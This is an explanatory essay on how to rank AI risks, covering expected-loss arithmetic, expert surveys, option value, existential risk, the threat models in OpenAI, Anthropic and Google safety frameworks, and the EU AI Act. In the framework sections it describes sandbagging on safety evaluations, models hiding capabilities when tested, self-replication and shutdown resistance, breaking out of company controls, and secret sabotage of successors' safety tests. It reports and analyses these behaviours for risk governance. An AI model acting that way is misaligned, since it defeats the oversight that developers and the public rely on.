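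AI is harder to assess this way than a reactor. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of a reactor's pumps and valves, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may fail in ways its designers didn't anticipate, and that developers keep changing it through further training. Their method therefore starts from a broad list of a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, and traces routes forwards to possible harms and backwards from them. The total still leaves out any route that nobody thinks of, so it may be too low even if every listed step is right.

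Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the evidence can't support precise probabilities. One band might cover expected losses of $1 billion to $10 billion, and the next $10 billion to $100 billion. These bands have real units, so they can be combined meaningfully, unlike scores from 1 to 5. But they are too coarse to rank risks of similar size. C and D differ by a factor of four, which is less than the width of one band.

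A list maker with full estimates doesn't have to reduce them to one number. Krisper recommends a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance of losing more than any chosen amount. If the four invented risks are independent, the chance of losing at least $2 billion is about 95%, at least $8 billion about 51%, and at least $1,000 billion about 1.5%. A government that could absorb $8 billion but not $1,000 billion would learn more from those three figures than from the total expected loss of $30.8 billion.

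### What experts' answers reveal about tractability

The MIT-led survey's two scenarios give a rough sign of how tractable experts think each risk is. With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 percentage points to 12%. The estimate for environmental harm fell by only five points to the same figure, if PPC Land's starting figure is right.

The larger fall may be partly because a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall. If mitigations halved every risk, one that started at 20% would fall by ten points and one that started at 10% would fall by five, even though both were equally tractable. Saeri and colleagues give two other possible reasons: experts may think the risks with larger falls are easier to reduce, or mitigations for them may already be under way. Their survey can't separate the three explanations.

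Dividing each fall by the starting figure removes the simplest form of the headroom effect:

| Risk | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | About 10 | 58% |
| Dangerous capabilities | About 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralization | 7 | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 5 | 29% |

The estimates for competitive dynamics and environmental harm both started at about 17%, so their starting points don't explain why the estimate for competitive dynamics fell twice as far. Experts probably consider environmental harm harder to reduce with practical measures. One wrote that large models and data infrastructure would keep consuming energy. But different experts rated the two risks, which may explain some of the difference. The survey also didn't give the cost of the mitigations, so the drops can't be used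 to work out how much harm each dollar would prevent.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) tied tractability to a specific budget. The survey, conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covered 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. To rate importance, experts scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. To rate tractability, they used the same scale to score how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score.

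| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
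| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The first five rows are the survey's top five. The areas in the last two rows had some of the largest gaps between importance and tractability. The experts considered access control as important as the third-placed area, but they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years for such problems. A funder with $500 million could therefore reasonably use a different order from one with $10 million.

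The exact ranking is weak evidence. Of 515 people invited, 53 took part, and most rated only a few areas. Three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area would have come third, with a promise score of 19.83. The researchers also say that every area in their top 15 averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50.

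The promise score has the same flaw as other products of ordinal scores. It multiplies two levels of agreement, and an expert can agree strongly that a benefit would be "significant" without thinking it would be huge. It would be safer to use the survey to find areas that score high on both scales than to rely on the difference between scores of 20.22 and 20.19. The answers date from December 2024 to March 2025, before AI agents became as capable and common as they are now.

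*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks security measures in two lists, one for importance and one for cost-effectiveness, instead of multiplying scores. The rankings are based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance. A free collection of trusted security guidance came first for cost-effectiveness, probably because it would be cheap. Systems for sharing information about incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, which makes them a good choice for readers who care about both.

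Three of the researchers could profit from the recommendations because they work for Irregular, which sells security tests of AI systems. Standards for such tests ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method or the recommendations favoured those interests. Separate lists for cost-effectiveness and importance also help, because readers can see that testing standards are not in the top ten for importance.

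### Permanence and the value of waiting

The economic argument for giving extra weight to irreversible harm comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In the simplest version of their model, a landowner must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or leave it alone. Development is permanent, and its future benefits are uncertain. An owner who waits may learn whether development is worthwhile and can still choose either option, but one who builds now can't reverse the decision if new information shows it was a mistake.

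Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the formula. If B₀ is the later benefit without development, B₁ is the later benefit with it, and E means the average over possible futures, then

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]).

The first term is the average result when the owner learns the facts and then picks the better option. The second is the result of picking whichever option looks better on average today. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns the facts can still make the same choice as before.

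The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to release an AI model for anyone to download, which it can't later undo. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the release is safe and brings $10 billion in benefits, and a 10% chance that it causes $50 billion in harm. Releasing the model now is worth $9 billion − $5 billion, or $4 billion on average, which is better than never releasing it. If a year of testing would reveal which case is true, the company could release the model only if it is safe, and the average would be $9 billion. The option value of waiting is the $5 billion difference, so waiting is better unless the delay costs more than that.

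As the OECD explains, this argument requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn. It applies even if nobody is especially afraid of losses. If the year of testing would reveal nothing, the option value is zero. The cost of a precaution can also be irreversible, for example when a company buys safety equipment with only one use, which may be a reason to delay the precaution too.

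Option value therefore supports adding a premium to irreversible harms, but not ranking them first regardless of size. In the four-risk example, D's expected loss is $15 billion below C's, so D would need a premium of more than $15 billion to rank first. The strict permanence rule would put D first even if its probability were one in a billion. OpenAI, by contrast, treats irreversibility as only one of several tests.

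### Existential risk and tiny probabilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a much stronger conclusion about one kind of permanent harm. An existential catastrophe is one that would end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. It would affect everyone who might otherwise have lived, as well as the people alive at the time. In a passage quoted by Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Bostrom estimates the expected loss at more than 10¹⁶ human lives, even without settling other planets. Reducing the probability by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth

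10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. Bostrom's rule of thumb, called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It applies to people who are trying to do the most good impartially.

If D counts as an existential catastrophe, the example's loss of $1,000 billion is far too low. At $1 million for each of 10¹⁶ lives, the loss would be $10²². D would then rank first by expected loss as long as its probability was above two in a trillion. It would also rank first by tractability, even if the budget prevented only 1% of the risk.

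Thorstad argues that such calculations are inflated. They depend heavily on assumptions about how long humanity would last if it avoided this particular disaster. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, it would survive for about five centuries on average. With ten billion lives in each century, 50 billion lives would be at stake, not 10¹⁶. D would then need a probability of about four in ten million to rank first by expected loss. That is 200,000 times the earlier figure, though still far below the original estimate of 0.005.

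Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also challenges maxipok. It accepts that the long-term future could matter most, but argues that many other actions rival existential risk reduction in expected value. If so, the size of the future alone isn't enough to decide which risk comes first.

Another objection is that probabilities too small for anyone to estimate would decide the whole ranking. No evidence can show whether a speculative route to extinction has a one-in-a-trillion or one-in-a-quadrillion chance of happening, yet that difference could move it above or below every known harm. A list maker who accepts the calculation may have to neglect certain, preventable deaths in favour of whichever speculative scenario involves the largest loss.

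Rejecting such gambles also has drawbacks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that every theory for valuing uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may recommend giving up a sure benefit, however good, for a minute chance of something enormous. It may allow someone to refuse an enormous potential gain to avoid a minute increase in risk. Or it may allow one prospect to be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. The last feature is especially awkward for a ranked list, since the risks might have no consistent order.

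A list maker could ignore any risk below a fixed probability, such as 0.1%, but the result would depend on how they divided the risks. D, at 0.5%, would stay on the list as a single entry. If someone divided it into ten equally likely routes to losing control, each would have a probability of about 0.05%, and all ten would fall below the cutoff. A cutoff should therefore apply to the combined probability of all routes to an outcome.

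## Choosing which dangers to track: the AI companies' threat models

AI companies avoid much of this arithmetic because they use their safety frameworks only to decide which dangers to track, not to rank biological weapons against cyberattacks, for example. For each danger it tracks, a company describes a threat model, which is a route from an AI capability to a specific harm, and a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work this way, though only OpenAI's framework lists the tests a danger has to pass to be tracked.

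### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk passes five tests. It based the tests partly on a framework from Meta. OpenAI measures each Tracked Category at every covered release.

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm |
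| Severe | The harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the harm at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it |

A risk has to pass all five of OpenAI's tests, so an extreme result on one can't make up for failing another, the way it can in a ranking by expected loss. A danger that could kill everyone would stay off the tracked list if nobody could measure the capability behind it.

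None of the tests measures how likely the harm is. In the previous section's invented example, risk C, the pathogen made with AI's help, had a probability of 1%, but it would still pass at one in a million if the route to harm made sense. Wrong outputs, which ranked first by tractability, and data leaks were far more likely, but their losses were too small to pass the severity test. Risk D, the lasting loss of human control, would pass the severity and permanence tests, but OpenAI could track it only if someone built a good evaluation for it.

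OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough for a particular release. The company also has other safety measures for smaller harms, so a danger that fails the tests may still get attention.

Whether a harm is net new depends on how someone describes it. Criminals were already shutting down hospitals' computers in 2021, so cyberattacks as such are not new. But an attack that needed 50 experts then and only one amateur now would count as net new, because OpenAI considers the attacker and the cost as well as the outcome. Almost any harm that AI makes cheaper could pass this test if someone described it in enough detail, so the severity test does more to keep the list short.

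A harm passes the last test if it is either immediate or irreversible. A power cut across a continent would pass because it harms people at once, even though engineers can restore the supply. A gradual loss of control over AI research would also pass, because it might hurt nobody at first but still be impossible to reverse. Harms that are both slow and repairable fail, presumably because society has time to respond. Many of the economic harms in the MIT-led survey, such as unemployment, would probably fail for this reason.

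### Biological weapons, self-improvement and nuclear weapons

OpenAI doesn't publish a result for each test, but its thresholds and its reasons for changing the list show how it applies the tests to particular dangers.

Biological weapons meet the criteria for tracking most easily. A model could help someone with basic training make a known pathogen, which otherwise takes expert knowledge and laboratory skill. Specialists wrote OpenAI's evaluations, which cover five stages of making a weapon, from first idea to release, and test whether a model can use tools to order materials. OpenAI judges whether the help is net new by comparing it with what someone could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions, and society has few safeguards against it.

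OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in the same Tracked Category. It prioritizes the biological evaluations because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the results as indicators for both. This saves work, but a model that was unusually good at chemistry and poor at biology could reach a dangerous level of chemical capability without the evaluations showing it.

AI self-improvement is a harder case because a model doesn't hurt anyone just by speeding up research. OpenAI worries that new abilities could arrive faster than the company could find their dangers, until people lost control of the system. When OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category in 2025, it called the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It also called the acceleration "hard-to-track" and the consequences "hard-to-predict", which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that evaluations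 closely track the potential harm. Evaluators can measure how well a model does research much more easily than how much harm would follow.

A model reaches the High level for self-improvement when, compared with 2024, it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level when it meets either of two indicators. The early indicator is an AI agent that does research better than human scientists. The late indicator is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, such as four weeks instead of 20, with that pace sustained for several months.

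The late indicator is easier to verify, but OpenAI would have to wait for it. If "several months" means three, AI would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before OpenAI could say the model had crossed the threshold.

In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its Research Categories, which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five tests. Nuclear weapons are severe enough for any list, but governments keep the expertise needed to build a working bomb secret, and OpenAI concluded that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". A company without access to those secrets can't write reliable questions about them or grade a model's answers.

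OpenAI also pointed to physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. These obstacles affect how likely the danger is more than how well it can be measured, since a model can't supply uranium. A classified evaluation lent by a government would solve only the measurement problem. In the meantime, OpenAI tests whether its models refuse to help with weapons, which it can do without knowing whether the help would have worked.

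In the same revision, OpenAI split the Model Autonomy category from the first version of the framework into three. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, became a Research Category. So did autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, gain resources and resist shutdown. OpenAI considered the threat models for these two too immature to track.

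A Research Category can still affect a release. One such category is a model's ability to act alone for long periods. If a model has this ability and reaches High in any tracked area, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment. Another is sandbagging, where a model does worse on a safety evaluation than it would in real use. OpenAI may respond by assuming that the model has the highest level of ability it plausibly could.

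OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework in autumn 2026. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further and called for a broader approach. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

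### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, names the dangers it tracks but does not list criteria for choosing them. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What crosses it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them |
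| Novel chemical and biological weapons | AI that can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | AI with wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, on which people rely heavily, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage with lasting effects |
| Automated research | AI that fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large, leading research teams in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself |

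Anthropic set its two weapons thresholds with different attackers in mind. For novel weapons, it imagines a team with millions of dollars and people who have recently finished PhDs at top universities, but none of the few hundred specialists in the world who could lead the work. The resulting weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A safeguard that stops a student may not stop this team, which could spend months looking for a way around it.

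The threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". A model could therefore do the damage without hurting anyone at the time. For example, if it secretly weakened the safety tests for its successors and raised the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 4%, it would double the expected loss.

If engineers found the tampering a week later and repaired the tests, the chance would return to 2%. Anthropic notes that sabotage would generally be irreversible only if nobody noticed it. Whether the harm is permanent therefore depends partly on how well a company monitors its own systems.

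This threshold also depends on how people use a model. The same model could be above the threshold while it writes code for its successor and below it while it answers questions without access to the company's computers. A developer could therefore get back below the threshold by removing that access, without making the model less capable. OpenAI's High and Critical levels, by contrast, describe only ability.

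Automated research covers several fields, but Anthropic's evaluations focus on AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess than the others. Anthropic also says that current systems are probably strongest in this field, and that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats. Measurability therefore affects which dangers Anthropic tests first, whereas OpenAI uses it to decide which ones to track. A model that was poor at AI research but excellent at weapons research could in principle cross Anthropic's threshold in a field that Anthropic tests less.

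Anthropic considers a model to have crossed its threshold for AI research in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Progress compounds, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

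Anthropic clarified the second definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July clarification covers a case in which AI tools double the speed of research while a chip shortage halves it, leaving overall progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

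Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report must state the criteria Anthropic uses to choose its threat models, cover at least the threats behind the four thresholds, and estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic can therefore add a danger without rewriting its policy, but someone who reads only the policy can't tell what would lead Anthropic to add a new one. By contrast, anyone can apply OpenAI's tests to a danger that OpenAI has left out.

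### Google's capability levels

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need. It calls this set a Critical Capability Level. Since April 2026, it has also had Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These are a lower tier than OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories.

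| Level | What crosses it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical levels** | | |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattack | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, with severe results | 2+ |
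| Faster AI research | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automated AI research | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |
| **Tracked levels** | | |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A material risk of attacks that cause significant harm | Case by case |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Google can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control | Case by case |

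The security levels broadly follow a RAND scale for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also imply a ranking, with automated AI research first, faster AI research second, and the other three critical levels tied for third.

Google ranks these risks more by how much good extra security would do than by how bad the disaster would be. It argues that automated defences and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage from a stolen model that is good at hacking, so stricter security wouldn't be worth the harm to innovation. Defences against some biological and other weapons are harder to build, but the attackers who would gain the most from a model that helps with those weapons probably couldn't steal it. For automated AI research, Google recommends very strong security despite the harm to innovation, because a thief with enough computers could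 soon build something far more dangerous.

Google selected its areas because early research suggested that severe risks were most likely to arise there. OpenAI's tests don't use likelihood this way. But Google gives no probabilities and sets no minimum likelihood, so outsiders can't check whether a danger it left out is less likely than manipulation, where Google calls the research "nascent".

Google has unusually direct evidence of how much its models can help with AI research, because it can look at how much they have sped up its own work as well as at their evaluation scores. It can rely on its own experience here because it doesn't expect anybody to put much more effort into AI research than it does. In contrast, someone who wanted to build a weapon with a Google model might put far more effort into it than Google's evaluators do, so the company needs to assume that the model can do more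 than the evaluations show.

### Differences among the three companies

The table compares the dangers for which each company has a threshold.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | High level | Own threshold | Critical and tracked levels |
| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Critical level | Own threshold | No separate level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | No separate threshold | Same levels as biological weapons |
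| Cyberattack | High and Critical levels | No threshold of its own | Critical level |
| Automated AI research | High and Critical levels | Part of the research threshold | Two critical levels |
| Misaligned systems | Several Research Categories | Own threshold | Tracked level |
| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework since 2025 | No threshold | Exploratory critical level |

All three companies have full thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. They also all address misaligned systems, but only Anthropic gives them the same status as weapons.

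The companies' different treatment of nuclear weapons shows that the way a company groups dangers can determine which ones it lists. Google faces the same secrecy laws as OpenAI, but its list includes nuclear weapons because it groups them with biological, chemical and radiological ones. A broad category can pass a measurability test because one part of it is easy to measure. A company could also evaluate biology thoroughly, barely touch nuclear physics and still report that it had tested the whole category. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds also covered all four kinds of weapon, but its 2026 thresholds name only chemical and biological ones.

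The largest difference concerns cyberattacks. OpenAI tracks them for two reasons. A model that removes the need for skilled hackers could greatly increase the number of attacks. And a model that can act alone for long periods might use its hacking skills to break out of OpenAI's controls, which would make it harder for the company to manage every other danger on its list.

Anthropic doesn't explain in its policy why it has no cyber threshold. The reason may be that the policy covers only the catastrophic risks Anthropic prioritises most, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to the company's usage rules and research. Most cyberattacks are far less severe than that. But OpenAI's Critical level includes attacks on military and industrial systems, which could also be catastrophic in Anthropic's sense.

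Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems may cover some cyber dangers, since a model might need hacking skills to sabotage its developer. It wouldn't cover a criminal who uses an obedient model to attack a power grid. Anthropic can still test for hacking ability and restrict it, but its policy doesn't set a level of that ability at which the company must reconsider its safeguards.

The companies also measure an AI system's contribution against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline, and Google compares with a world without generative AI. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 5% with a 2023 model and 12% with a new one. The new model adds ten percentage points over the 2021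 baseline and seven over the 2023 baseline. If a company set its threshold at eight points, the model would cross it using the 2021 baseline but not the 2023 one.

A fixed baseline stops small increases from adding up unnoticed. In the same example, if five generations of models each added two percentage points, none would look alarming compared with the one before, but together they would raise the chance from 2% to 12%.

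When the companies later judge their safeguards, they can compare their models with whatever rivals have released by then. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements in a similar case, but only if it announces the change, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. The least careful company could therefore lead the others to weaken their safeguards, even if the dangers on their lists stay the same.

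### The dispute over measurability

The best argument for OpenAI's measurability test is that a company has to be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance for its automated evaluations. A model that reaches one may need further study, and if the company's safety group decides that the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release. Without an evaluation, nothing would start this process. Managers who wanted to release a model could say it was still below the threshold, and nobody could prove them wrong.

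The test also keeps a list from filling up with dangers that nobody can act on. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it dropped the levels "low" and "medium" because it had not used them in its practical work.

But a measurability test favours dangers that somebody already knows how to measure, which aren't necessarily the worst ones, as the case of nuclear weapons shows. This preference can also reinforce itself, because a company evaluates its tracked capabilities at every major release and learns more about them each time, while evidence about the others builds up slowly. To address this, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and evaluations for its Research Categories, but that helps only with dangers it has already put in one of those categories.

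Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made a related objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. He argued that a company has to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems. Good evaluations can take years to develop, and models improve quickly, so if a company waits for an evaluation before tracking a danger, the danger may arrive first.

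A threshold isn't necessarily useful just because the capability can be measured, either. A company can test whether a model can copy itself without knowing how much harm the copying would do. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. In October 2024, it decided that replication abilities at the original level didn't require stronger safeguards, and it reduced the threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more testing.

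Capabilities can also become harder to measure as models improve. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and needed more subjective judgement than the company would like. Models may also learn to recognise when they are being evaluated and hide what they can do. If OpenAI applied its measurability test strictly, it could stop tracking a danger when tracking mattered most, because models had become too capable to evaluate.

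Anthropic responded to its own difficulty by acting without a clear measurement. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI also acted without a clear measurement when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Google applies the same idea in its level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches as soon as Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control.

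So a threshold can trigger action without a precise evaluation, as long as uncertainty counts as a reason to act. How precise the evidence needs to be depends on what the action costs. If safeguards cost c and would prevent an expected loss of B when the model has crossed the threshold, they are worth having if the probability that it has crossed is above

p = c / B.

For example, if the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $2 billion of expected loss, the tipping point is 2.5%. Two evaluators who put the probability at 20% and 60% should both want the safeguards. They would need a better evaluation only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of 2.5%. OpenAI's requirement that evaluations closely track the potential for harm is therefore stricter than necessary for many decisions.

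A company can almost never rule out a danger completely, so one that acts on uncertainty might restrict many harmless models. Acting on uncertainty also shifts the debate to how much evidence of safety is enough. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, but admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. It would prefer that outside bodies judge the arguments.

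The same problem affects OpenAI, even in the areas it can measure well. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how sure the company has to be that they work. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its leadership makes the final decision. Leadership would still have to use judgement even if it knew exactly what a model could do.

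Measurability makes more sense as a condition for an automatic trigger than for getting on the list. A company could track a severe danger that it can't yet measure and state in advance what it will do while it remains unsure. OpenAI already does this to some extent by attaching possible responses to its Research Categories.

This approach works poorly for nuclear weapons, because people without access to the secrets can't say whether the chance that a model gives decisive help is 0.1% or 10%. With the costs in the example above, the safeguards would be justified at 10% but not at 0.1%. Someone with access would have to run the evaluation. OpenAI plans to work with US national security officials on how best to assess nuclear risks, and a government laboratory could keep its test questions secret and still tell the company whether a model had crossed a threshold. Whether a danger is measurable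 depends on who measures it, but OpenAI's measurability criterion covers only evaluations that OpenAI can build or adopt.

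## Choosing what to regulate: tiers, named risks and damage thresholds in law

Lawmakers can't change a statute as easily as an AI company can rewrite its own list of dangers, and they have to describe each danger clearly enough for a company to know in advance whether a duty applies. Probability estimates are a poor basis for such a duty because two honest assessors can reach very different figures for the same product. The EU, California and New York have instead sorted AI systems by use, named particular risks or set a minimum amount of damage. The US government's guide to generative AI lists 12 risks and lets each organisation decide which comes first.

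### Tiers by use in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines risk by probability and severity, and that definition is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the current text. But nobody has to calculate either one to find a product's tier. Lawmakers judged whole kinds of use in advance, so a system's tier depends on what it is for. Hiring software, for example, is in the same tier however careful the company behind it is.

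| Tier | Example | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring people on their social behaviour | Since February 2025, with two additions since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk because of a listed use | Software that ranks job applicants | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk because of product safety | Software that diagnoses disease from scans | From 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
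| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters | No duties specific to a tier |

In July 2026, EU lawmakers changed the AI Act's timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They also gave companies with older image, audio, video and text generators until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

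As a result, the duties now in force don't follow the order of the tiers. In December 2026, a company must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, but a company whose software decides who gets a job interview doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, not to any drop in the danger from hiring software.

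The delay could have effects long after 2027. A high-risk system on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same model. If a company sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can still sell that version to private employers in 2035 without meeting the requirements, which gives it a reason to avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

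The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. Or its use can appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

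A system with a use on that list is exempt from the tier if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Software that converts CVs to a common format would probably be exempt, but software that scores the applicants would not. A system that profiles people, that is, uses their personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk.

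The company that makes the system decides whether an exemption applies. It has to document its reasoning and register the system, but it saves money if it decides that one does. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026, but in July it was still consulting on a draft, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

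### Adding a use to the EU's list, or taking one off

The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add a use without a new law. The use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as uses already on the list. The European Parliament or the EU's member governments can block the change within three months.

*Article 7*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the Commission 11 factors to consider. They include how widely people use the system, what harm it has already caused, how many people it could hurt, whether those people can opt out, and how much good it does. The factors cover likelihood, severity and permanence in some form. They also cover tractability, since the Commission has to consider whether existing laws already reduce the risk. But the Act doesn't weight the factors, so two careful officials could rank the same uses differently.

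The permanence factor can't distinguish one use from another, because under the Act, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse, and only those harms can put a use on the list. A wrongly refused loan and a death therefore both count as hard to reverse.

Removing a use from the list is also harder than leaving it off in the first place. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses any significant risk and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Suppose officials scored risks from 0 to 10, the mildest use on the list scored 6, and anything above 2 counted as significant. They couldn't add a use that scored 4, but if it were already on the list, they couldn't remove it either. Lawmakers' original choices will therefore tend to last.

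It is unclear whether the Commission can use this power yet. The Act grants it for five years from August 2024, but the same website gives 2 December 2027 as the date Article 7 starts to apply.

Adding a new area or a new prohibition takes legislation. The July 2026 amendment banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for these purposes, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A maker can therefore move a general image generator out of the prohibited tier by adding good safeguards, whereas hiring software stays high-risk however well a company builds it.

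The same amendment made the high-risk tier smaller. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Lawmakers also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into the machinery rules by August 2028. A factory robot could then be as dangerous as before and face similar rules, but it would no longer appear in a count of systems under the Act's high-risk requirements.

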